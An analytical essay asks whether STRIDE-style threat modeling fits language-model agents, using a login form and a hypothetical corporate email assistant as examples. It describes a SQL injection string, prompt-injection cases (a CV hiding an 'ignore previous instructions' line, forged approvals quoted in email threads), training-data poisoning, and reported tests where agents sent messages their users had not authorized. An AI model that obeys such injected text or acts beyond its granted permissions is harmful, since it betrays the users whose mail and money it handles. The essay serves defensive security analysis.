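# Does component-based threat modeling suit language models?

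## What is component-based threat modeling, and what does it take for granted?

Threat modeling is working out how someone could attack a system, preferably before the system is finished, and deciding what to do about each possibility. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, defines it as analyzing representations of a system, usually drawings, to find concerns about security and privacy. In component-based threat modeling, the analyst divides the drawing into parts and the data flows between them, then looks for threats at each part and each flow.

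Microsoft did much to shape the method. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of the process, dates the company's first written version to 1999. Microsoft's checklist of threat types, STRIDE, has become the field's de facto baseline, according to Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). Shostack later reduced the practice to four questions, which he explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

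### Four questions about a login form

When a visitor to an online shop types a name and a password into the login form, a program on the shop's server looks them up in a database of accounts.

The first question is "What are we working on?", and the usual answer is a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element. The visitor and browser together are an external entity, meaning something the builders don't control. The login program is a process, which is running code. The accounts database is a data store. The data flows are the four arrows that connect them. The browser sends the name and password to the program, the program sends a query to the database, the database returns the matching row, and the program sends the browser a yes or a no.

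Microsoft's engineers added a dotted line, called the trust boundary, to these standard symbols. Shostack draws one wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. In the shop's diagram, it runs between the browser and the server. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues that set out the method for outside developers, recommends drawing everything beyond the line simply as an external entity, because an attacker can do anything there. For example, the shop's web page may limit names to twenty characters, but an attacker can send the server a longer name without using the page.

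Analysts differ on how to treat flows that stay inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, divides the system into eight zones and treats flows within a zone as secure. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on such flows but still examine them, since a database that the analyst assumed was on the same machine may be on another.

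The second question is "What can go wrong?" Microsoft used to have its engineers brainstorm answers but found that some structure worked a lot better, according to its *STRIDE chart* (2007). It gave them a list of six threat types, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | At the login form |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in as another customer |
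| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a stored password, or the query on its way to the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having logged in, and the shop cannot show otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies the accounts table |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of login attempts keeps customers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary visitor gains an administrator's rights |

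Not every threat applies to every element. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* points out that a data store doesn't run at any privilege level, so elevation of privilege doesn't apply to it. In Hernan and colleagues' version, the analyst checks a process for all six threats, an external entity for spoofing and repudiation, and a data flow or data store for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The login form therefore needs 23 checks: six for the program, two for the visitor, three for the database and twelve for the four flows.

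The number of checks grows quickly with the size of the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed a real business system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. They counted 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, for which the same rule gives 166 checks. They also cite an earlier evaluation by Scandariato and colleagues, which found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missing threats.

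This tedious work gives an analyst a better chance of noticing unglamorous attacks. Hernan and colleagues analyze a system that collects sales figures from a firm's sales force. They discuss its data flows at length, then turn to a published list of ways people tamper with data flows. The first item is replay, which means sending a valid message a second time. Their discussion had not covered replay, and a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could have used it to double his results.

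The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack lists the options as mitigating the risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. He prefers this wording to "How are we going to fix that?" because a fix is only one of the possible answers. Microsoft's process in 2008 ranked the options from most to least preferred: redesign the feature, use a standard protection, use a home-made one with caution, or accept the risk in accordance with policy. Accepting a risk was therefore part of the method long before language models.

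The last step is to answer "Did we do a good job?" In 2008 this was largely a mechanical review, in which reviewers checked that the diagram matched the finished code, that someone had gone through the threats for each element, and that each threat had a mitigation. Shostack now also wants to know whether penetration testers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, find fewer or milder problems than before. This remains the weakest of the four steps. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, still found established metrics lacking.

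### A complete repair: SQL injection

One of the 23 checks at the login form concerns tampering with the query. SQL is the language in which programs put requests to a database, and a careless developer builds the request by pasting the visitor's input into a line of it. (A real shop would store a scrambled form of the password, which changes nothing here.)

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'
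```

Now a visitor enters `tom' or '1'='1` as the name and any nonsense as the password. The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1' AND password = 'x'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is now "the name is tom, or the password is x". Tom's row satisfies it whatever his password is, so the visitor is logged in as Tom. The visitor has spoofed a customer by tampering with a flow. This attack is called SQL injection, and the underlying fault is that the database executed data as an instruction.

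The repair is the parameterized query. The developer writes the command first, with placeholders where the input belongs, and hands over the input separately:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

After the repair, the database responds to the same malicious input by looking for a customer literally named `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. The input comes from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a software security foundation. The guide claims that the repaired database will always distinguish code from data, whatever the user supplies. Developers therefore don't need a list of dangerous inputs, as they would if they filtered out suspicious characters. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), from CISA and the FBI, calls such filtering brittle and notes that attackers frequently get around it.

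A placeholder in a parameterized query can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP advises developers to have their code choose those names from a fixed list of permitted ones. A larger problem is that developers do not always use parameterized queries. The database system MySQL has offered prepared statements, the feature behind them, since 2004. Yet CISA and the FBI wrote their alert after attackers had used SQL injection against thousands of organizations, through a file-transfer product whose developers had not used parameterized queries. Where developers do use them, they remove the whole class of attack, so they are a good standard for what "fixed" can mean.

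### What analysts take for granted

The four questions assume very little, and Shostack says people can ask them about crossing a busy street. The assumptions come from the usual way of answering them, which is to draw a diagram, go through a checklist, and find a repair for each item. Jedrzejewski and colleagues conclude that researchers and practitioners built their methods explicitly for deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says the method developed in a world of known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable failure modes. The method makes at least five assumptions.

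Each component has a specification. The login program's can be one sentence: let a visitor in only if the name and the password match the same row. An analyst can compare the code with that sentence and find that the pasted query violates it. Without a specification, the word "secure" has no meaning. The essay *How to solve secure program synthesis* makes this point and includes SQL injection among its examples of what a specification can rule out. Abrams and Zelkowitz (1995) had said more bluntly, in *Striving for correctness*, that there is no security without correctness. Builders often leave the specification unwritten, though somebody could write one for a login program in an afternoon. Hernan and colleagues thought the lack of criteria for success was perhaps the biggest single problem in secure design.

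Component-based threat modeling assumes that the ways a component can fail will fit on a list. STRIDE per element is based on work by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, who reviewed recorded vulnerabilities and found that certain threats cluster at certain kinds of element. Shostack does not claim the list is universal. He says it covers the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expects other organizations to change it. The list may therefore be incomplete, but the method assumes that failures are of a few recurring kinds and that whoever discovers a new one can add it for everybody else.

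Analysts assume that a system can be built to keep data from being run as commands. The login form failed to do this, but SQL makes it possible. Its grammar distinguishes commands from values, so the database can enforce the difference once the developer has marked it.

Developers set each component's privileges at design time. In OWASP's example, a login page only needs to read the username and password columns, so its database account should have read-only access. The sign-up page needs to insert rows, so it uses a different account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for phone apps. An Android developer knows the fixed set of tasks the app will perform and chooses permissions to match, which the user sees at installation. A reviewer can then read the code and check whether the app needs the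 permissions it requests.

A repaired flaw stays repaired, at least until someone changes the code. A parameterized query that stops the malicious name once will stop it every time. Security people care about this more than other engineers do. Hernan and colleagues observe that a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by accident may not matter in ordinary use, but an attacker will deliberately create the conditions that trigger it.

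Microsoft's 2026 article goes further and overstates the older position when it says that traditional threat modeling assumes risks "can be 100% mitigated". Hernan and colleagues wrote that builders may never be able to prove that a defense is perfect. They also acknowledged that an analyst who has dealt with every threat to every component can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it, because threats often appear only when someone combines parts that were safe on their own. For example, a program that was never meant for the internet faces new threats once someone connects it.

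### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking a token is called sampling, and the randomness means that the same input can produce different outputs.

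A developer who builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "You help employees with their email. Be brief." When a user makes a request, the software combines the system prompt, the request and any material the task needs, such as a document, into one input text, which the model then continues.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools. The system prompt describes the available tools, such as a search function. If the model's output contains a request to use one, ordinary software carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants information about an event from recent emails. The agent searches the mail, retrieves the relevant messages, writes a summary and saves it to a file, using a tool for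 every step except writing the summary.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The name dates from 2022 and was chosen to recall SQL injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in something the model will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction, much as happened at the login form. Shostack reports in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) that he keeps a harmless example on his own website, a comment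 asking any language model that summarizes the page to include praise for his training courses.

### An email assistant

A hypothetical firm of 2,000 people gives every employee an email assistant. The assistant is an agent that reads each message as it arrives, searches the employee's mailbox when it needs more information, and can send mail in the employee's name without prior approval.

The diagram has two external entities, the employee and anyone outside the firm with an email account. Inside the firm are five processes: the mail server, the assistant program, the language model, a search tool and a send tool. The assistant program is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads the output and runs whatever tool the output specifies. The data stores are each employee's mailbox, a file that holds the system prompt, and a log of every tool call.

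One trust boundary separates the firm from the outside world, and mail crosses it in both directions at the mail server. Another surrounds each mailbox, because the assistant has the permissions of the employee it serves and cannot open a colleague's mail.

A supplier emails an employee in purchasing to ask whether the firm has approved an invoice. The mail server puts the message in her mailbox. She has told the assistant to handle routine questions from suppliers, so the program joins the system prompt, her standing request and the supplier's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to search for the invoice number. The program runs the search, adds the three emails it finds to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a short reply to the supplier and a request to send it. The send tool passes the reply to the mail server, which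 delivers it outside the firm.

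## Which of its assumptions does a language model break?

In the email assistant's diagram, the mail server, the search tool and the program that joins them are ordinary software, and an analyst can go through them with the usual checklist. The method's assumptions become questionable only for the language model, though people who agree on that give different reasons.

In February 2026, Microsoft gave three ways that language models break the assumptions of component-based threat modeling. A model is nondeterministic, so an analyst has to consider a range of behavior instead of a single outcome. Developers optimize it to be helpful and compliant, which makes it easier to manipulate when instructions and data are mixed together. Tools and memory let one failure cause others. Christodorescu and colleagues list four challenges from a computer security standpoint: the system's security depends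 on a component that works only with some probability, the right permissions change with each task, there is no clean boundary for enforcing them, and the agent takes on new instructions while it works.

Tools and memory make failures more serious, but ordinary programs also call other programs and store data. The debate often conflates the five remaining properties: random sampling, the lack of a specification, the mixing of instructions with data, permissions that depend on a request in ordinary language, and users' desire for agents to follow new instructions. Both lists begin with random sampling, which probably matters least.

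### Random sampling

Christodorescu and colleagues argue by comparison with a processor's no-execute bit, a setting that marks a region of memory as data. If an attacker smuggles code into that region, the processor always refuses to run it. Training a model never to do something gives a developer roughly the guarantee of a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. If a check stops 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

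The image combines two ideas: the bit sometimes fails, and it fails by chance. Engineers can largely remove the chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain where it comes from. The software picks tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Without a fixed seed, the output is a draw from a probability distribution. With one, it is

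*Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*)

where *S* is everything the model receives, *P* the probabilities it computes for the next token, *R* the state of the generator and *D* the rule for picking tokens. If the arithmetic is also the same each time, nothing on the right-hand side is random.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it takes the most probable token every time, a setting known as temperature 0. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was server load. Computers round off when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different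 order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. After he fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Determinism slows inference. In He's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and also describes seeds that make sampled output repeatable. In a test for *CoRun* (2026), each of three models produced the same tokens for a prompt whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32. This held for all 32 prompts with sampling switched on, though the outputs were at most eight tokens long. These results support the claim in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem.

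Suppose the firm accepts this tradeoff and gives everyone a deterministic email assistant. The security team can now replay an incident exactly, and a test that passed yesterday will pass today. But the team still can't predict how the assistant will handle tomorrow's email, because an email with even one word changed is a different input.

Small changes of this kind do matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the wording of six sets of multiple-choice questions without changing the right answers, for instance by adding typos or extra spaces. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points under whichever change to the wording hurt most. Choosing the worst change inflates that figure a little. They also ran each version only once, so some of the drop may be leftover noise from the server, though such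 noise should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer a current model, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still describes sensitivity to wording as well documented.

The experimenters chose those changes in advance and kept them harmless, whereas an attacker chooses changes for their effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from much the same group as Christodorescu and colleagues, accepts that a deterministic model can still produce prohibited actions when an adversary alters the input. Determinism may even help an attacker a little, because someone who can test attacks on an identical copy of the system knows that whatever worked there will work again.

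### No specification to check against

A model accepts almost any text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody can list what a model will do with each.

The model is difficult to analyze because nobody has one sentence that gives the right response to all its possible inputs, not just because there are so many of them. The login form also accepts more names than anyone could try, but an analyst doesn't need to try them. One sentence gives the right response to every name, and the parameterized query treats all names alike.

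Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, say that a specification should provide both a description of what the task should achieve and a way to verify that a given output achieves it. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation. "Handle routine questions from suppliers" provides neither, because it doesn't define which questions are routine or give a test for whether a reply is acceptable.

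Developers do publish long documents on how their models should behave, but test results suggest that these are not specifications of the kind the login program has. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios that force a choice between two of a document's principles. The models' behavior diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and strong divergence was a good predictor of contradictions or gaps in the documents themselves.

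The lack of a specification makes the checklist hard to apply to the model. One of the six questions about any process is whether someone can tamper with it. Every email the assistant reads is supposed to change its output, so the analyst can't identify tampering from a change alone and would need to know what the output should have been.

Exact rules are possible for some outputs. Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. A minimum price would have prevented this. The firm could likewise forbid its assistant to send attachments outside the company. Such a rule covers only one kind of action and does not determine what the model will try to do.

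### Instructions and data in one stream

Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is available. Parameterized queries work by enforcing a distinction that SQL already makes between instructions and data. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, which includes the supplier's message in the same way as the system prompt.

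Developers can put markers around the supplier's message, train the model to prioritize the system prompt, or scan incoming mail for suspicious instructions. David C thinks these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The markers are themselves tokens, and training gives the model only a tendency to treat them as boundaries. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

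This argument is not conclusive for all future models. Computer memory holds only numbers, and engineers still added a no-execute bit. Christodorescu and colleagues leave open whether someone could build a model that provably separates instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defenses inside the model.

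A better reason for doubt is that the model has to use the data. A processor can store a customer's name without the name affecting what it does next, but a supplier's question has to affect an assistant's answer. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acts on data at all, the data must influence its later outputs. Even if the model follows no instructions in a supplier's email, it may copy a false account number from it into a payment request.

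### Permissions that depend on the request

The login page's database account can have read-only access because the page's developer knows what the page is for, but an agent's developer does not know what the next user will ask. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser and receives the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". On GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track problems, the agent only needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it.

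A person or a program has to work out these permissions from the user's words. Clearing the agent's input before each new task would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the earlier input stays, it may include an attacker's text, which could influence which new permissions are chosen.

Users also leave much unsaid. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this without an attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent's user had authorized one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the organization. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user added that external communication needed their sign-off. The same sentence reduced the rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, from 65% to 12%. It served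 the same purpose as account permissions do for the login page, but less reliably.

Seeing legitimate requests first also helped. In another of their tests, a user delegated a type of action to an agent, and a later message asked for something beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of these excessive requests when it had seen no earlier requests, and 7% when it had first seen a run of legitimate ones. The drawback is that an attacker who shapes the early messages can also shape what the agent treats as normal.

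Once an agent's permissions are decided, the system still needs a place to enforce them. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that distinguishes posting a comment from deleting an issue. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a fuzzy security boundary. Operating systems have layers where a request has a clear meaning, such as "open this file", but many agents turn a sentence directly into clicks without such a layer.

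A developer can still set an outer limit in advance, so that the email assistant cannot open a colleague's mailbox, whatever anyone asks. But the limit has to allow every task an employee might set, so it will allow more than the current task needs.

### New instructions that users want followed

Christodorescu and colleagues regard prompt injection as the harmful use of a function that people want, the ability to follow instructions found in data. Training models never to follow such instructions would break the agents. An agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is a set of instructions from outside. In the GitLab example, an agent summarizing issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to summarize both.

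They compare this function to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches new code while it runs. Web pages do this constantly, often with scripts from other companies, and browser makers have needed several overlapping mechanisms to make the danger tolerable. The page's owner can list the sites that may supply scripts and can have the browser check that a script has not changed since the owner approved it. The browser also limits which data a script can read and can confine outside material to an isolated frame. Google still discourages Android app developers from loading code dynamically.

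A browser can identify where a script came from, because it fetched the script from an address, and it can confine the script. An agent often cannot identify who wrote a sentence, particularly when one email quotes another, and it cannot isolate a sentence within the model's input. A web page's owner also decides beforehand what the page may load, whereas people give an agent an incomplete task so that it will find the rest of the instructions itself.

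Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that an attack doesn't have to tell the model to ignore anything. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if that claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false. A defense that disregards every such claim will also block legitimate requests.

Their argument compares two situations in which the assistant has exactly the same evidence, but the approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. The assistant must therefore pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It wrongly pays the forger with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. This is also true of a deterministic assistant, for which *p* is exactly 0 or 1.

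The proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist. Asking the user, looking up the approval in the firm's records, or requiring a cryptographic signature may each let the assistant distinguish the true claim from the false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each method can verify only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others. Their reply seems right for an assistant that must answer all kinds of mail without help, but much less so for one that only processes refunds.

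### What analysts already knew how to handle

A skeptic could say that little of this is new. A human clerk with the same email and the same evidence would face the same choice about the refund. Large programs rarely have complete specifications either. Stoica and colleagues admit that most specifications are somewhat ambiguous, and that describing and testing every possible behavior of a software system is notoriously difficult. Analysts have dealt for decades with programs, machines and people that do not behave the same way every time.

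The reply about specifications is partly right, since probably nobody has a complete specification of the firm's mail server. But an analyst can write down the requirements that matter for security, such as that the server delivers a message only to the addresses on it, and then read the code that implements them. A language model has no section of code that decides which suppliers' questions are routine. Stoica and colleagues note that even someone with all of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, would have trouble finding the cause of a wrong answer.

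Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, can be unpredictable and still have a specification. Thinking Machines Lab describes processors in which many cores add to one total in whatever order they finish. When the order affects whether the result is correct, programmers call the fault a race condition. They can recognize the fault because they know which results are correct, and they can fix it by forcing the order. A bank's software may process two payments in either order, so long as no money appears or disappears. That rule applies to every order, and a programmer can check the code against it.

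Predictability and specification are therefore separate questions:

| | Adequate specification | No adequate specification |
|---|---|---|
| Same output every time | Login program | Language model with a fixed seed |
| Output can vary | Concurrent payment system, generator of encryption keys | Language model as usually deployed |

Cryptography depends on chance and is among the most dependable parts of computer security. An attacker who guesses a random 128-bit key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. After 2⁶⁰ different guesses (more than a billion billion), the chance is still only 1 in 2⁶⁸, or about 1 in 300 billion billion. A system must also resist attacks cleverer than guessing. For many systems, cryptographers base that resistance on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is too hard to solve in practice. The assumption could be wrong,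 but it is precise, and as long as it holds, it limits every attacker with realistic computing power, including attackers with methods nobody has thought of.

Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the corresponding assumption for an AI agent would be. If a model resists 99% of the attacks in a test, that figure is an average over the attacks chosen for the test, and it doesn't limit how often a different attack could succeed. The objection to a probabilistic no-execute bit is that nobody can bound its failures, since one that failed at random once in 2¹²⁸ attempts would be perfectly good.

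Faulty hardware is a closer comparison, because engineers do estimate its failure rates from tests and can then build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. If three sensors each fail 1% of the time and the system goes with the majority, two or more will fail together only about 0.03% of the time. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three copies of the same model reading the same malicious email do not, and using different models may not help enough. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker can defeat a model and the guard that checks it at the same time, using attacks prepared separately for each.

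People seem to be the best remaining precedent. Employees have no specification, follow instructions in ordinary language and can be fooled by forged approvals, yet firms manage to give them access to money. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. Christodorescu and colleagues ask when engineers should treat a model as a program and when they should treat it as a human prone to mistakes.

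In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan contrast language models with people. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They write that no worker would obey, but language models do. Models now obey such instructions less often than they did. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told Llama 3.3 70B to summarize emails containing about 4,300 human-written injections and flag anything suspicious, it sent none of the messages the attackers wanted.

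Subtler attacks worked much better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to get another copy to send a reply its user had not authorized. In one case, the target recognized a plain version of the email as a prompt injection. The attacking model then forged a message in which the user gave permission and quoted it further down the thread. The target treated it as the user's own instruction, a mistake a busy clerk might well have made too.

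But an attacker can't practice on a clerk the way it can on a model. The attacking model had three runs of up to 15 attempts at each scenario, with feedback after every failure, and it nearly always found an email that worked. It could read the target's system prompt, which a real supplier may not be able to do, but its best emails usually worked unchanged on models from OpenAI and Google. A clerk who received a fifteenth version of a suspicious request would probably remember the other fourteen, but a fresh copy of a model would not. The firm's 2,000 assistants also all run on the same model, whereas its 2,000 employees differ in what they notice.

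*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) names as the central open problem how to guarantee the security of an application with a nondeterministic planner, adversarial language among its inputs and partly hidden intermediate states. The problem would be about as hard if the planner were deterministic. The remaining difference from older systems is that the assistant both lacks a specification and faces an attacker who searches for failures. The firm could test its assistant on a large sample of ordinary mail and expect similar results next month if there were no attacker. With a specification, it could check the assistant against every possible email at once, including those that only an attacker would write.

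## Do diagrams and threat lists still find what can go wrong?

Finding a threat is easier than ruling one out. An analyst who has no specification for the email assistant can still draw its parts and think of ways they could cause harm. Security people disagree about whether data-flow diagrams and STRIDE still help with this. Shostack would keep both and add a second threat list for the model. Others have rewritten STRIDE's six threats for AI or written new lists for each layer of an agent. Some safety engineers would start from the commands a system can give and work back to what might cause a harmful one.

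### Keeping STRIDE and adding to it

Shostack argues that analysts can draw language models in ordinary data-flow diagrams, with no new symbols. He proposes that they apply STRIDE to the whole system, then look for eight more threats, abbreviated PHANTOM-B, wherever the system calls a model.

| Threat | At the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A stranger's message tells the model to forward the mailbox |
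| Hallucination | The model tells a supplier that the firm has approved an invoice, though no email says so |
| Anthropomorphization | The developers write "never reveal prices" in the system prompt and expect the model to feel bound by it, as an employee would |
| Non-explainability | A supplier complains about a refusal, and nobody at the firm can say why the model refused |
| Training issues | Someone planted documents in the training data that change the model's behavior when it meets a certain phrase |
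| Over-reliance | Employees stop reading the replies that go out in their names |
| Missing security engineering | In the rush to launch, nobody limited who can read the log |
| Biases | The model is curter with suppliers whose names look foreign |

Shostack's list is for people who use a model, not for companies that train one. A firm that uses a model can't change the training data, but it can consider the danger of poisoned data when it chooses a model. Shostack cites research that about 250 planted documents can be enough to poison a model, across a wide range of model sizes. He leaves out defenses because they change faster than the threats.

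He also wants analysts to use the eight to get from a general worry to a specific threat, not to classify threats, so he doesn't mind if a threat fits under several headings or none. Other work suggests he is right, because two papers classify the same threat differently and settling which is correct would not make any system safer. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) puts indirect prompt injection under elevation of privilege, while *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi) puts it under tampering.

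A threat list used as a set of prompts gives an analyst little idea of when to stop looking. Shostack suggests checking for at least one threat of each type, but an analyst could do that and still miss the most damaging one.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz are much more critical of the old methods, which they say fail on probabilistic systems. Yet they keep all six STRIDE categories and redefine each one. Tampering becomes poisoning a model or its training data. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model. Elevation of privilege becomes getting around the model's safety training. They also keep the data-flow diagram, with labels for what they call probabilistic trust boundaries.

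This translation loses some of what ordinary STRIDE covers. In ordinary STRIDE, information disclosure at the email assistant includes anyone reading mail without authorization. The new version covers disclosure of what the model memorized in training, which matters much less to a firm whose secrets are in its mailboxes. To be safe, an analyst would have to go through both versions, which is close to what Shostack recommends.

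### STRIDE at the email assistant

The analyst has to decide what kind of diagram element the model is before counting threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi discuss this choice for a system that answers patients' and doctors' questions. They ran their own copy of a model and drew it as a process, so all six threats applied. If they had drawn it as a data store, they would have skipped spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had rented the model from a provider, they would have drawn it as an external entity, and the main threats would have been spoofing and repudiation.

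That last option is a mistake because it would take tampering off the model's list of threats, even though a rented model is just as easy to manipulate as one on the firm's own computers. The analyst might still find prompt injection at the flows that lead to the model. So Shostack seems right that the diagram needs no new symbol, but the firm should draw its model as a process wherever it runs.

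Drawn that way, with fifteen data flows, the email assistant needs 88 checks: 30 for the five processes, 4 for the two external entities, 9 for the three data stores and 45 for the flows. Most of them concern ordinary software, and they turn up threats that are easy to forget while everyone is talking about prompt injection:

- Someone could edit the file that holds the system prompt and change how all 2,000 assistants behave.
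- The log of tool calls contains text from private emails, and the administrators who can read the log may have no right to read the mailboxes.
- An outsider can write under the name of a supplier the firm knows.
- An employee can deny having wanted a message sent, and the log will show only that her assistant sent it.
- Thousands of long emails could delay everybody's replies or run up the bill for the model.

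Several checks can lead the analyst toward the worst outcome, in which the assistant sends the mailbox to a stranger. When she checks the model for tampering, she notices that a stranger's email becomes part of its input. When she checks the send tool for elevation of privilege, she notices that someone who should only be able to email an employee could end up sending email as that employee. When she checks the flow from the mail server to the outside world for information disclosure, she wonders what could leave that way. To see the whole attack, she still has to combine three facts: strangers' text reaches the model, the model can search the mailbox, and the model can send mail.

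It is unclear how much STRIDE contributed to Nagaraja and Bahsi's result. They identified threats mainly from a list of known attacks, which they assembled from ordinary security threats, OWASP's top ten risks for language models, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. OWASP's list and ATLAS both already included prompt injection. They used STRIDE to decide where to look for the attacks on their list. This is a good way to work, and the replay attack on the sales system was found in a similar way. But their result provides little evidence about whether STRIDE would lead an analyst to an attack that nobody has cataloged yet.

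### Layers instead of data flows

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) objects that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats unique to AI, such as poisoned training data, and doesn't explicitly consider how several agents affect one another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published his alternative, MAESTRO, which has seven layers: the model, the data operations, the toolkit for building agents, the infrastructure they run on, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the "ecosystem" in which agents meet users and other agents. The analyst goes through a list of threats for each layer.

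For the email assistant, the mailbox attack would come under "agent tool misuse" in the ecosystem layer. An analyst would have to read through many threats to find it, because Huang lists 38 for the top five layers alone. Some, such as false ratings in a marketplace for agents, don't apply to this assistant. A more serious weakness is that the layers don't show which data can reach which tool. The mailbox attack depends on that, so the analyst would still need the data-flow diagram.

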